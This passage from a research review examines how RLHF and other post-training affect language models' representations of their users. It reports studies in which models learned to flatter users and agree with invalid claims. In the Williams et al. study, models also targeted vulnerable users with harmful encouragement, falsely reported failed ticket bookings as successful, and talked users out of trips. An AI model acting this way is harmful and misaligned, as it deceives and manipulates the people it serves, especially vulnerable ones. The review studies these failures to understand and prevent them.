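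This comparison measures only the model's outputs. The 200-fold increase could come from a new representation, a stronger signal or a new link, and we can't tell which from word probabilities alone. Applying the same sequence to users would require probes and steering at each stage. DPO does not use reinforcement learning, so the drop after DPO does not show an effect of reinforcement learning.

### Why RLHF is hard to credit

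Researchers often attribute sycophancy, the best-studied form of adapting to a user, to RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports this view with a theoretical analysis of how optimising for human preferences can increase agreement with a user's stated position. But the analysis concerns behaviour and is compatible with any of the four changes inside the network.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports tests of three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks at every major training checkpoint. Sycophancy was typically well established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so preference training was probably not its main cause. Older results conflict. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models in 2023, but the blogger nostalgebraist could not reproduce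 this with OpenAI's base models. Wei and colleagues found that both larger model size and instruction tuning increased sycophancy.

Sycophancy can grow without any change in how a model represents its user, and its internal causes remain poorly understood, as *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) notes. The opinion heads are the most direct evidence about these causes, but they cannot show that RLHF in the strict sense is responsible. Tam points out that Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 with SFT, rejection sampling (generating several replies and keeping the best for further training) and DPO, and used no reinforcement learning. Human preferences may well have strengthened those heads, but the example conversations used in SFT may have done so too.

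The Qwen comparison in Minder and colleagues' table isolates reinforcement learning, and the revised crosscoder revealed no new features in it. But that training was for reasoning, which would not obviously lead the model to learn about users, whereas training for human approval might.

A base model may already contain some effects of RLHF. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about being withdrawn from service, it described itself as an AI assistant "created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". Its pretraining data evidently included text about such assistants, and probably text by them. If RLHF had taught earlier models to adapt to beginners, a new model could learn the same habit in pretraining by predicting those models' conversations. Researchers comparing its base and chat versions would then attribute the habit to pretraining,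 even though it originated in the earlier models' RLHF.

SFT can pass on earlier RLHF in the same way. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the SFT data that Šekrst examined, compared with 0.28 in a close substitute for OLMo 2's pretraining data. Earlier chat assistants often used this phrase, so they probably wrote some of the examples. OLMo 2 could therefore imitate replies that human raters had shaped in another model, although its own developers used no RLHF.

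The measured effect of RLHF also depends on the SFT that came before it. If SFT has already trained the model to adapt to beginners, RLHF has less to add, and measurements before and after the RLHF stage will show a small effect. The same RLHF might have a large effect on a model whose SFT examples were not adapted to the reader. To separate the effect of human approval from that of the starting point, researchers would need to train copies of the same model that differ only in the feedback they receive.

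## Consequences for manipulation and helpfulness

A model that recognises a beginner's question can define technical terms and explain each step. It could also use that information to predict which mistakes the beginner will overlook, and so win approval for a bad answer. *Language Models Model Us* compares the harmful use to a long con. To keep a victim's trust through a complicated set of lies, a con artist needs to know in detail what the victim will believe. A language model would likewise have to infer far more than age or gender, including how credulous the user is. A good teacher needs much of the same information, because students often reject an explanation that conflicts with what they already believe.

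### Adaptations that an informed user would endorse

Choi and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that an adaptation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. One of their examples of harm is incorrect coding advice for a novice programmer. Suppose a novice asks for a script that saves web form entries in a database. The model might add comments and explain how to run the script, and a user who knew exactly how the model had adapted its reply would presumably approve. It might also leave out the check that stops attackers from inserting commands through the form, because a novice will be happy with short code that works the first time. An informed user would object to that unless the model mentioned the omission. Both adaptations depend on the same inference, so a researcher who found a representation of "beginner" in the activations would not know which to expect.

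The test is harder to apply to another of their examples, in which a model infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. Suppose the user believes that the neighbours are listening through the walls. They would reject a reply that confirmed this if they knew it was false. But if they still believed it and learned only how the model had chosen its reply, they might well endorse the reply. They might also reject gentle disagreement on learning that the model had classified them as paranoid. The test works only if "fully informed" includes the facts about the neighbours, and then someone other than the user has to decide what the facts are, which is easy for a missing security check but much harder for a disputed medical or political question.

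Developers can't rely on asking users whether a model is sycophantic. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Training on the approval of vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They trained it with KTO, which uses single replies labelled good or bad. They repeated this training over several rounds, each time on replies from the latest version of the model, and regarded it as a stand-in for stronger reinforcement learning methods.

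| Situation | What won approval from the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | Advice that led the user to take the step, which the simulation made pleasant | To leave out the drawbacks |
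| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, and the model began giving them within a few rounds. Its earlier replies had been almost entirely harmless, except for some of its advice on risky steps.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote background descriptions implying that a person either was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

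Exploiting a rare group pays only if the model can recognise its members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful reply wins approval from 90 per cent of vulnerable users and 10 per cent of the others, while a responsible reply wins it from 30 per cent and 80 per cent. For a user who is vulnerable with probability $p$, the harmful reply earns more when

$$0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p) \;>\; 0.3\,p+0.8\,(1-p)$$

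which requires $p$ to be above 0.54. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a cue has to be about 57 times as common among them as among the others to raise the probability that far.

A description of a gullible patient who depends on a chatbot easily meets that standard. Williams and colleagues report that the model also targeted vulnerable users when the descriptions did not call them gullible, but some consistent difference between the groups must have remained. Real users may rarely give such clear evidence. The experiment shows that being rare does not protect vulnerable users, but it does not measure how often a model would recognise them in ordinary conversation.

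The result from Williams and colleagues is good evidence that a model can learn to use cues about its users selectively, but it does not show that approval training built a new representation of the user. They measured what the model wrote and did not compare its activations before and after training. The starting model could probably already distinguish a dependent patient from an independent one, since the descriptions differed in plain words, and training may only have linked that difference to the reply.

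The safeguards they tried worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each training round. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead manipulated users by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

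Standard tests would have missed much of this. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely changed after training, and when only 2 per cent of the therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores, but the harmful behaviour continued. When the researchers had a model reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer reading that reasoning might also have missed the problem.

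The researchers observed all of this with simulated users, whose weaknesses they had chosen. They also found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not unique to Llama.

### How much human raters reward agreement

Real preference data contain a milder version of the same incentive. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, then used those features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's probability of winning a comparison by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

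Sharma and colleagues also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning stage of Claude 2. Two forms increased: biased feedback on users' work and repetition of users' mistakes. Both were already present when the stage began, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contributed to them.

In another experiment, the researchers generated up to 32 replies and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This selection reduced repetition of users' mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning with the same reward model had increased it. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so the reward cannot be the only thing that affects how often models repeat users' mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* criticizes earlier research for often leaving it unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two increases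 sycophancy.

A preference for agreement is also harmless if the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore classified users' claims by whether they were valid before asking which replies people preferred. It used Anthropic's data, data from Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between the replies of two models) and Community Alignment (a collection from annotators in five countries). The figures below show, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

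| Type of claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement involves valid claims. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, where people voted on answers to their own questions and strongly favoured replies that endorsed invalid moral claims. This fits the earlier argument that approval from users creates a stronger incentive to tailor replies than approval from contractors. However, the three datasets also contain different questions, and a language model judged both the claims and the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general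 with reward.

Researchers tested the effect of the reward itself by training copies of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct whose training differed only in the instructions given to an AI judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, one judge rewarded the value and another its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained to show the opposites. The copy trained to show the value had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the average gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

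This isolates the effect of the reward, which comparisons between base and chat models cannot do. But the researchers deliberately picked values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and when 20 values were chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. No humans supplied the feedback, and nobody measured the activations. The experiment therefore shows that changing the reward can change how readily a model agrees, but not whether the model's representation of its user changes too.

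### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

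The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, based on measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. Shortly afterwards, in its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

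OpenAI's update is unusually direct evidence that ratings from real users can make a deployed model more sycophantic, although it combined several changes and OpenAI didn't publish separate measurements of each. It is poor evidence about user models, because a model can flatter everyone without any information about who they are, and can validate a doubt just by responding to the sentence that expresses it.

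OpenAI also mentioned cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested for a similar effect in 14 post-trained models from five companies. They wrote messages in which an invented person made a questionable claim, and sometimes put a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

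The models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 34 per cent for these people and 14 per cent for those who seemed open to disagreement.

These results could mean that the models inferred what each user wanted to hear and adapted to it, or that they treated text related to a claim as support for it, without representing anyone. The second explanation is possible because the researchers wrote each claim to suit a particular person, so the matching profile probably covered the same subject. Long conversations taken from a different invented person also increased agreement by about 2 points, which a match with the user cannot explain. Presenting the same profile as a description of the user's colleague could help distinguish the two explanations. If agreement rose just as much, the effect would not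 depend on a model of the user.

### Persuasion with and without personal information

If detailed knowledge of a person made a model much better at changing their mind, user models would be a serious political risk. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100.

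The researchers tried three kinds of personalisation. They put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations paired with this information and nine demographic and political facts, or gave all this information to a reward model that selected the replies. The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

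| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, all three methods | 0.43 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | 0.26, possibly due to chance |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (Llama 3.1) | 2.32 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (models post-trained by their developers) | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
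| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | 3.50 |

No form of personalisation added more than 1 point in any study. Post-training mattered more, since the two versions of GPT-4o were similar in size and apparently differed mainly in post-training.

At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Llama's parameters stayed the same, so the reward model's contribution did not depend on a change in how Llama represented people. The reward model may have inferred something about the person from the conversation, but the experiment did not test this.

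User models may contribute more to persuasion than the 0.43-point gain from personalisation. The models without personalisation still had the conversation to work from, so the gain measures only the effect of the additional information. It is also an average. If personalisation shifted 2 per cent of people by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points. Nothing in the published results suggests such a split, but an average would largely hide an effect on a small group such as Williams and colleagues' vulnerable users.

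A later comparison with human experts also suggests that information matters more than tailoring. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared current models with elite competitive debaters, among others. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. After coaching that included practice against the AI, debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

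The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds, to match the debaters. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

The AI lost its lead when its messages were shortened, which suggests that it had not been winning through superior insight into each person. Shorter messages may also have left it less room to tailor its arguments, and participants did report feeling less understood. But their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as much. The experiments had no personalisation condition, so they cannot measure the effect of personalisation directly.

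Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 also increased donations more than conversations with professional canvassers did. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. The effect of AI conversations on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months.

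For political persuasion, the main concern should be that models can make many claims that people can't check. In the 2025 experiments, selecting replies with a reward model made Llama more persuasive and its claims slightly less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. In the 2026 experiments, people who received a larger number of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their conversation partner had made things up. An informed user would object to false claims, but a model can make the same false claims to everyone without representing any individual user.

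A language model's representation of its user matters more for harms that depend on treating people differently, such as encouraging one patient's drug use while advising another against it. Average persuasion scores are a poor way to detect these harms.

### Help that fits the person

Adapting to a user can also go wrong when nobody intends to persuade them of anything. When Chen and colleagues steered a Llama-2-Chat model's representation of its user towards low socioeconomic status, the model generated the false claim that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. Someone on a tight budget might welcome a cheaper connecting flight as the first suggestion, but is unlikely to want false information about direct flights.

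Chen and colleagues built their probes into a dashboard that shows the model's estimates about the user beside the conversation and lets the user change them. In a small user study, participants liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased replies and feel more in control. This is encouraging, but feeling more in control does not mean getting better answers. Users may also assume that the display shows how the model represents them, although Garg's wording baseline suggests that it could reflect little more than their choice of words.

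A model could reasonably take a user's education into account when the user disagrees with it. If a mathematician rejects its proof, for example, the model has good reason to check the proof again. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, a forum post, reports that Llama abandons correct answers more readily when users seem educated. One participant in the discussion suggested that this might be the best possible behaviour. Another replied that the users had given no argument and that Llama had not rechecked the mathematics before conceding. Llama's concessions were shortest in the condition where it conceded most often, whereas rechecking would have made them longer.

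The habit could harm both users who seem educated, who get less correction when they are wrong, and users who seem uneducated, who may meet more resistance when they are right. Neither group would be likely to endorse it. A model that checked the calculation whenever anyone objected would serve both groups better, and it could still use its estimate of the user's education to decide how to explain the result.

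### Showing beliefs, correcting them or changing the reward

Developers could respond by showing users how the model represents them, letting someone correct that representation, or changing what training rewards. How well each would work depends partly on which view of the representation is right.

If pretraining supplies the user model, a display of it could cover almost anything that writing reveals about its author, including stereotyped guesses that the user would want to know about. It would also need to separate the user from the author of any letter they paste in. If approval training adds its own distinctions, the most important attributes may be whether the user will check an answer and whether they respond well to flattery, which a display limited to age and gender would miss. If the sceptical view is right, the display may show what a decoder extracts from the text rather than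 something the model uses. Developers should therefore show an attribute only after steering has confirmed that it affects the model's replies.

Even an accurate display of how the model classifies a user could do harm. A user who fears surveillance, for example, may be distressed to learn that the model has classified them as paranoid. Choi and colleagues also propose guardrails that would stop a model from adapting to attributes the user did not mean to disclose. These guardrails would not require showing the classification to anyone.

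Correcting a belief inside the network works best if many replies depend on one shared representation, wherever it came from. This is difficult in practice, because when the Munich researchers changed one belief in Llama, others often changed too. If the sceptics are right, an edit meant to change the model's belief about the user's age might change only the style of its replies. Developers could then do better by changing the text the model is given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising user profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for factual correction. This would work whichever of the three views is right, but leaving out the profile also removes information that could make the correction easier to understand.

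Changing the reward would have the deepest effect if approval training creates the language model's representation of its user, because the change would remove the training pressure to form one. If pretraining creates the representation, a better reward would only change how the model uses it. The model could still recognise vulnerable users, and later training on their approval might quickly teach it to exploit them again, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. A sceptic could support changing the reward without settling any question about representations, because developers can check the effect on the model's replies.

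It is less clear what the new reward should be. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with the false booking, since the user will be angry at the airport. It would help less with the paranoid user, who might remain grateful for years. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting feedback based on what the person giving it believes. A thumbs-up from someone who thinks they have a ticket would then count as evidence that they want a ticket, and would not reward the model for saying they have one. This brings the reward closer to the approval of an informed user, but it requires estimating what each person believes, and errors in that estimate would carry over into the reward.

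## An experiment that would isolate the effect of RLHF

Researchers could isolate the effect of RLHF with the following design, a proposal that combines methods from existing studies.

### Three copies of one checkpoint

The laptop example can supply the task. Experts and beginners ask about a faulty laptop, and the model can answer with a terse list of commands or a step-by-step explanation. Half of each group has a hardware fault and half a software fault, which the model has to infer from the symptoms. The researchers train three copies of a single SFT checkpoint on the same questions:

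| Copy | Training | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT copy | More SFT | Terse and step-by-step example replies, assigned at random |
| Fault-reward copy | Reinforcement learning | High scores for terse replies to software faults and step-by-step replies to hardware faults |
| User-reward copy | Reinforcement learning | High scores for terse replies to experts and step-by-step replies to beginners |

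In both copies trained with reinforcement learning, a suitable reply receives an average reward of 0.9 and an unsuitable one 0.3, so a model that gives everyone the same reply averages 0.6. Learning when to be terse raises the average under both rewards, but inferring who is asking raises it only under the user reward. Random scores would be a weaker control because they would give the copy nothing to learn.

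Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used a comparable design to study a different judgment, whether a human or an AI wrote a text. He fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 7B on the same 20,000 conversations. Depending on the version, he also added about 2,000 of these judgments with correct, stereotyped or random labels. One control replaced the judgments with an unrelated question about each text's topic, and another included neither. He trained each version with three random seeds.

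The starting checkpoint should not already favour terse replies for experts. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by balancing the training data in earlier stages between the groups being compared. In that study, the model then usually entered the last stage without a strong preference for either group.

All three copies should get the same number of training steps, but they may still change by different amounts. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that SFT quickly settles on a fairly fixed set of features, while reinforcement learning changes them more gradually. The researchers should therefore save each copy at several points during training and also compare copies with the same KL divergence from the starting model. This problem largely doesn't affect the main comparison, which is between the two reinforcement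 learning copies.

Reinforcement learning may also change the model too little to measure. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT raised the average reward on hard tasks from 0.31 to 0.83, and reinforcement learning then added about 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Before examining activations, the researchers should check that the user-reward copy has learned to answer experts and beginners differently. If it has not, unchanged activations would not be evidence about RLHF's effect.

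### How many runs are enough

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two somewhat different models. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le et al., 2026) measured which features of Qwen3-1.7B were active together before and after a short round of SFT. The distance between two runs with different seeds was more than half the distance between either run and the base model. A short run of reinforcement learning moved the model no further from its base than its reruns were from one another.

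They also give a limit on what a few runs can establish. Suppose that researchers train $n_1$ copies one way and $n_2$ another, and that the difference in training has no effect. The probability that every copy in one group still scores higher than every copy in the other is at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

With three runs of each kind this is 10 per cent, with four it is 2.9 per cent and with five 0.8 per cent, so four seeds per copy is a sensible minimum. The experiment should also be repeated from at least one other SFT checkpoint, because adding seeds would not show whether the result depends on the checkpoint.

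### Text that does not give the user away

The probes need test conversations in which word choice reveals little about expertise. One user could write "I taught the networking course that my brother failed", and another "I failed the networking course that my brother taught". The two sentences contain the same words, so a classifier that counts words cannot tell the users apart. A classifier that uses word order could learn that "I taught" suggests an expert, so the training conversations should contain neither "I taught" nor "I failed".

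Garg recommends reporting several baselines, each with more information than the one before. Here the baselines could use single words, then word sequences, then sentence embeddings from an unrelated network. Training a classifier on the words and activations together would also help. If it did no better than a classifier trained on the words alone, the probe would have found only information already present in the wording.

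The researchers should apply probes both to the user's words and at the start of the reply, because training can affect the two places differently. Laubrock trained probes on six base models and tested them on the post-trained versions, and vice versa. He measured performance as $d'$, which is 0 at chance and grows as the two classes become easier to separate. On the text itself, probes lost at most 0.15 on average when moved between models. At the start of the reply, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the last third of the layers.

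The small loss on the text may understate the change, because many of those probes already had the highest score the test allowed. An experiment on users should avoid test sets this easy, because they could hide a real change.

### Old probes and new ones

Suppose the experiment gave the following invented results for the user's expertise. The researchers train the old probe on the starting checkpoint and a new one on each copy.

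| Model | Wording baseline | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT checkpoint | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| SFT copy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Fault-reward copy | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| User-reward copy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The new probe's lead over the wording baseline doubles in the user-reward copy:

$$\frac{0.80-0.60}{0.70-0.60}=2$$

On Garg's scale, with a ceiling of 1, the share of the headroom that the probe recovers rises from 25 to 50 per cent. That share would double whatever the ceiling, but the ratio depends on the baseline, which has a margin of error of about three percentage points if there are 1,000 test conversations. The probe's lead over the baseline would grow by a factor of 1.8 if the baseline were 0.57, and by a factor of 2.4 if it were 0.63.

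Only part of the rise would be due to the user reward. The fault-reward copy reaches 0.73 although its reward doesn't depend on who is asking, so the difference between the rewards would account for only the remaining seven percentage points. Training could plausibly make probes more accurate whatever the reward. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that post-training made it easier for probes on OLMo-3 to tell true statements from false ones, however many labelled examples the probes had. The researchers could check this further by training probes for the type of fault, which should improve most in the fault-reward copy.

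The old probe stays at 0.70 in the user-reward copy, while the new one reaches 0.80. This suggests that the encoding changed, with the extra information lying along directions the old probe does not use. If both probes had reached 0.80, the simplest explanation would be a stronger signal along the old direction. If the old probe had fallen to 0.60 and the new one had stayed at 0.70, the direction would have moved without a gain in accuracy.

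The experiment should also test the new probe on the starting checkpoint. If it scores 0.80 there, the information was present before reinforcement learning and the old probe missed it, perhaps because it was trained on too few examples.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compared old and new probes during reinforcement learning on code. The probes identified which task a prompt had assigned to a given name. The old probe's accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.71, while the accuracy of newly trained probes fell only to 0.79. They warn that the old probe's drop cannot be divided neatly between a moved direction and lost information. An old probe can also fail because the activations have shifted or grown as a whole. Laubrock reduced this problem by rescaling each model's activations to the same average and spread before applying a probe.

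His random labels taught the model nothing valid about who had written a text and barely changed its answers to newspaper extracts. Yet on those extracts, probes moved between the base and fine-tuned models lost 0.86 in $d'$ at the answer position, compared with 0.22 when he added no judgments. An old probe's failure would therefore be evidence about the model's representation of its user only if the probe failed more in the user-reward copy than in the other two copies.

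### Steering the replies

To test whether a copy uses what the probe detects, the researchers should push its activations from "beginner" towards "expert" and count how many replies become terse. Pushing by the same distance in every copy tests how strongly the direction affects the reply. Scaling the push to the gap between each copy's expert and beginner activations also accounts for how strongly that copy represents the difference.

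Every copy needs its own control with random vectors. In the Munich study, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, random vectors changed one model's answers about twice as often as another's, so training could also make a copy easier to disturb in general.

The user-reward copy might have learned only to connect signs of expertise with terse replies. The researchers could check this by testing advice that earned no reward during training, such as which laptop to buy or whether to replace a battery at home. If steering also changed that advice appropriately, the copy would have something closer to a user model.

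### The same fact about three people

A probe for expertise might respond to any expert in the conversation. In the assignment test, an opening passage describes the user, the user's brother, and the human character the assistant plays, in random order. Each has either taught or failed a networking course, which gives eight versions of every conversation. The user then asks for help with a repair they will do themselves.

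Let $\Delta$ be the average change in the probe's score for "the user is an expert" when one person goes from having failed the course to having taught it. The probe's selectivity is

$$A=\Delta_{\text{user}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{assistant}}+\Delta_{\text{brother}}\big)$$

If the score rises by 0.4 for the user and 0.3 for each of the others, $A$ is only 0.1, and the probe mostly detects that somebody is an expert. If it rises by 0.4 for the user and does not change for the others, the probe detects information about the user in particular.

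The same calculation works for replies, with the share of terse replies in place of the probe's score. For a stricter test, the researchers could steer the model's representation of the user towards "expert", then ask for a note explaining the repair to the brother, who has failed the course. If the note also became terse, that would suggest that steering had changed the model's writing style or the expertise it attributes to everyone, not just the user.

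Selectivity could improve after training for reasons unrelated to users. Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared public OLMo 2 7B checkpoints and found that, from the base model to the SFT version, probes' accuracy at identifying the task assigned to a name rose from 0.79 to 0.95, while the model's errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials. Later stages changed both much less. A model that gets better at attaching facts to names will probably also get better at attaching them to the user, so the comparison is again with the fault-reward copy.

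### What each view predicts

The researchers should apply all the tests to the base model too, using plain text without a chat template for every model, and then repeat them with the template where the model has one. The three views lead to different expectations:

| Measurement | Approval creates the user model | Pretraining supplies it | Probes detect only wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| New probes on the base model and SFT checkpoint | Close to the wording baseline | Clearly above it | Close to it |
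| New probes on the three copies | A rise only in the user-reward copy | Similar accuracy in all three | Close to the baseline in all three |
| Old probe | Little to find in any copy | Works in all three, at least on the user's words | Works only where familiar cues appear |
| Steering | Changes suitable advice only in the user-reward copy | Already has some effect in the base model, and perhaps more after the user reward | Changes tone, or advice to everyone |
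| Assignment test | Selective for the user only after the user reward | Already keeps people apart in the base model | Responds to an expert of any kind |
| Result that would count against the view | Probes and steering work as well before the user reward as after it | Probes beat the baseline only after the user reward | Probes beat every wording baseline, and steering changes advice for the user alone |

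The invented results fit none of these columns. The score of 0.70 before reinforcement learning counts against the idea that approval creates the representation from nothing. The rise to 0.80 counts against the idea that RLHF changes only how the model uses the representation. Together, the two scores would support a mixed account, in which RLHF adds to information that earlier training produced.

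If the user-reward copy adapted its replies, its probes scored the same as before, and steering its representation of the user by the same amount now changed more replies, the training would have strengthened the link between that representation and the model's behaviour.

None of this shows that reinforcement learning is necessary. To test that, a fourth copy could learn by SFT to imitate the user-reward copy's finished replies. If its activations changed in the same way, the cause would be learning to give tailored replies, whether through SFT or reinforcement learning.

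### A cheaper version with public checkpoints

Developers of commercial models rarely release the intermediate stages of post-training, which is why the researchers behind *BODHI* (2026) trained most of their own. But several open families are available stage by stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the following checkpoints, which its researchers downloaded in late September and early October 2026 without needing special access:

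| Models | Available stages |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Base, SFT, DPO, first reinforcement learning stage, final |
| OLMo 2 7B, 13B and 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT, DPO, final |
| Zephyr 7B | Base, SFT, DPO |

For the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used 13 further checkpoints from within the reinforcement learning stage. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), announces the release of the intermediate checkpoints from base training as well. Researchers could use these to find out when information about an author or addressee first appears.

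Running the same tests on these checkpoints does not require training a new language model. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled base, SFT and later checkpoints from seven model lines, so the comparison could extend beyond OLMo.

The results would be much harder to interpret, because the data, the training method and the amount of earlier training all change from one stage to the next. Each stage is usually run only once, so nobody can tell how much a rerun would differ. The OLMo models also have no stage of RLHF in the strict sense, since their reinforcement learning stage mainly rewards answers that a program can check. A change between SFT and DPO would suggest an effect of preference training, but it could also come from new prompts or more training.

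One compromise is to rerun the later stages of training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes OLMo 2 1B models trained through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on public data, with the same post-training settings for a treated model and its control. A similar rerun could replace the last stage with training on the fault reward in one model and on the user reward in another.

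### Small models, simulated users and linear probes

A model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to infer expertise from an indirect clue, whatever the reward. Light training could also hide an effect. Laubrock trained a small set of added weights on about 2 per cent of OLMo 2's SFT conversations, but this did not reproduce the decline in authorship judgments that the full SFT caused. If the user-reward copy showed no change under such light training, the result would not apply to a commercial model.

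The rewards in this design are also simpler than human approval. A program that knows each user's label can score millions of replies, but it applies fixed criteria, while real beginners differ in what they like and sometimes misjudge an answer. Language models that simulate users tend to be too cooperative and may reveal their assigned expertise more clearly than a person would. A positive result would show that a reward that depends on the user can change a model's representation of that user. Showing that human approval does so would require ratings from the people who asked the questions and a separate measure of their expertise, such as a short quiz.

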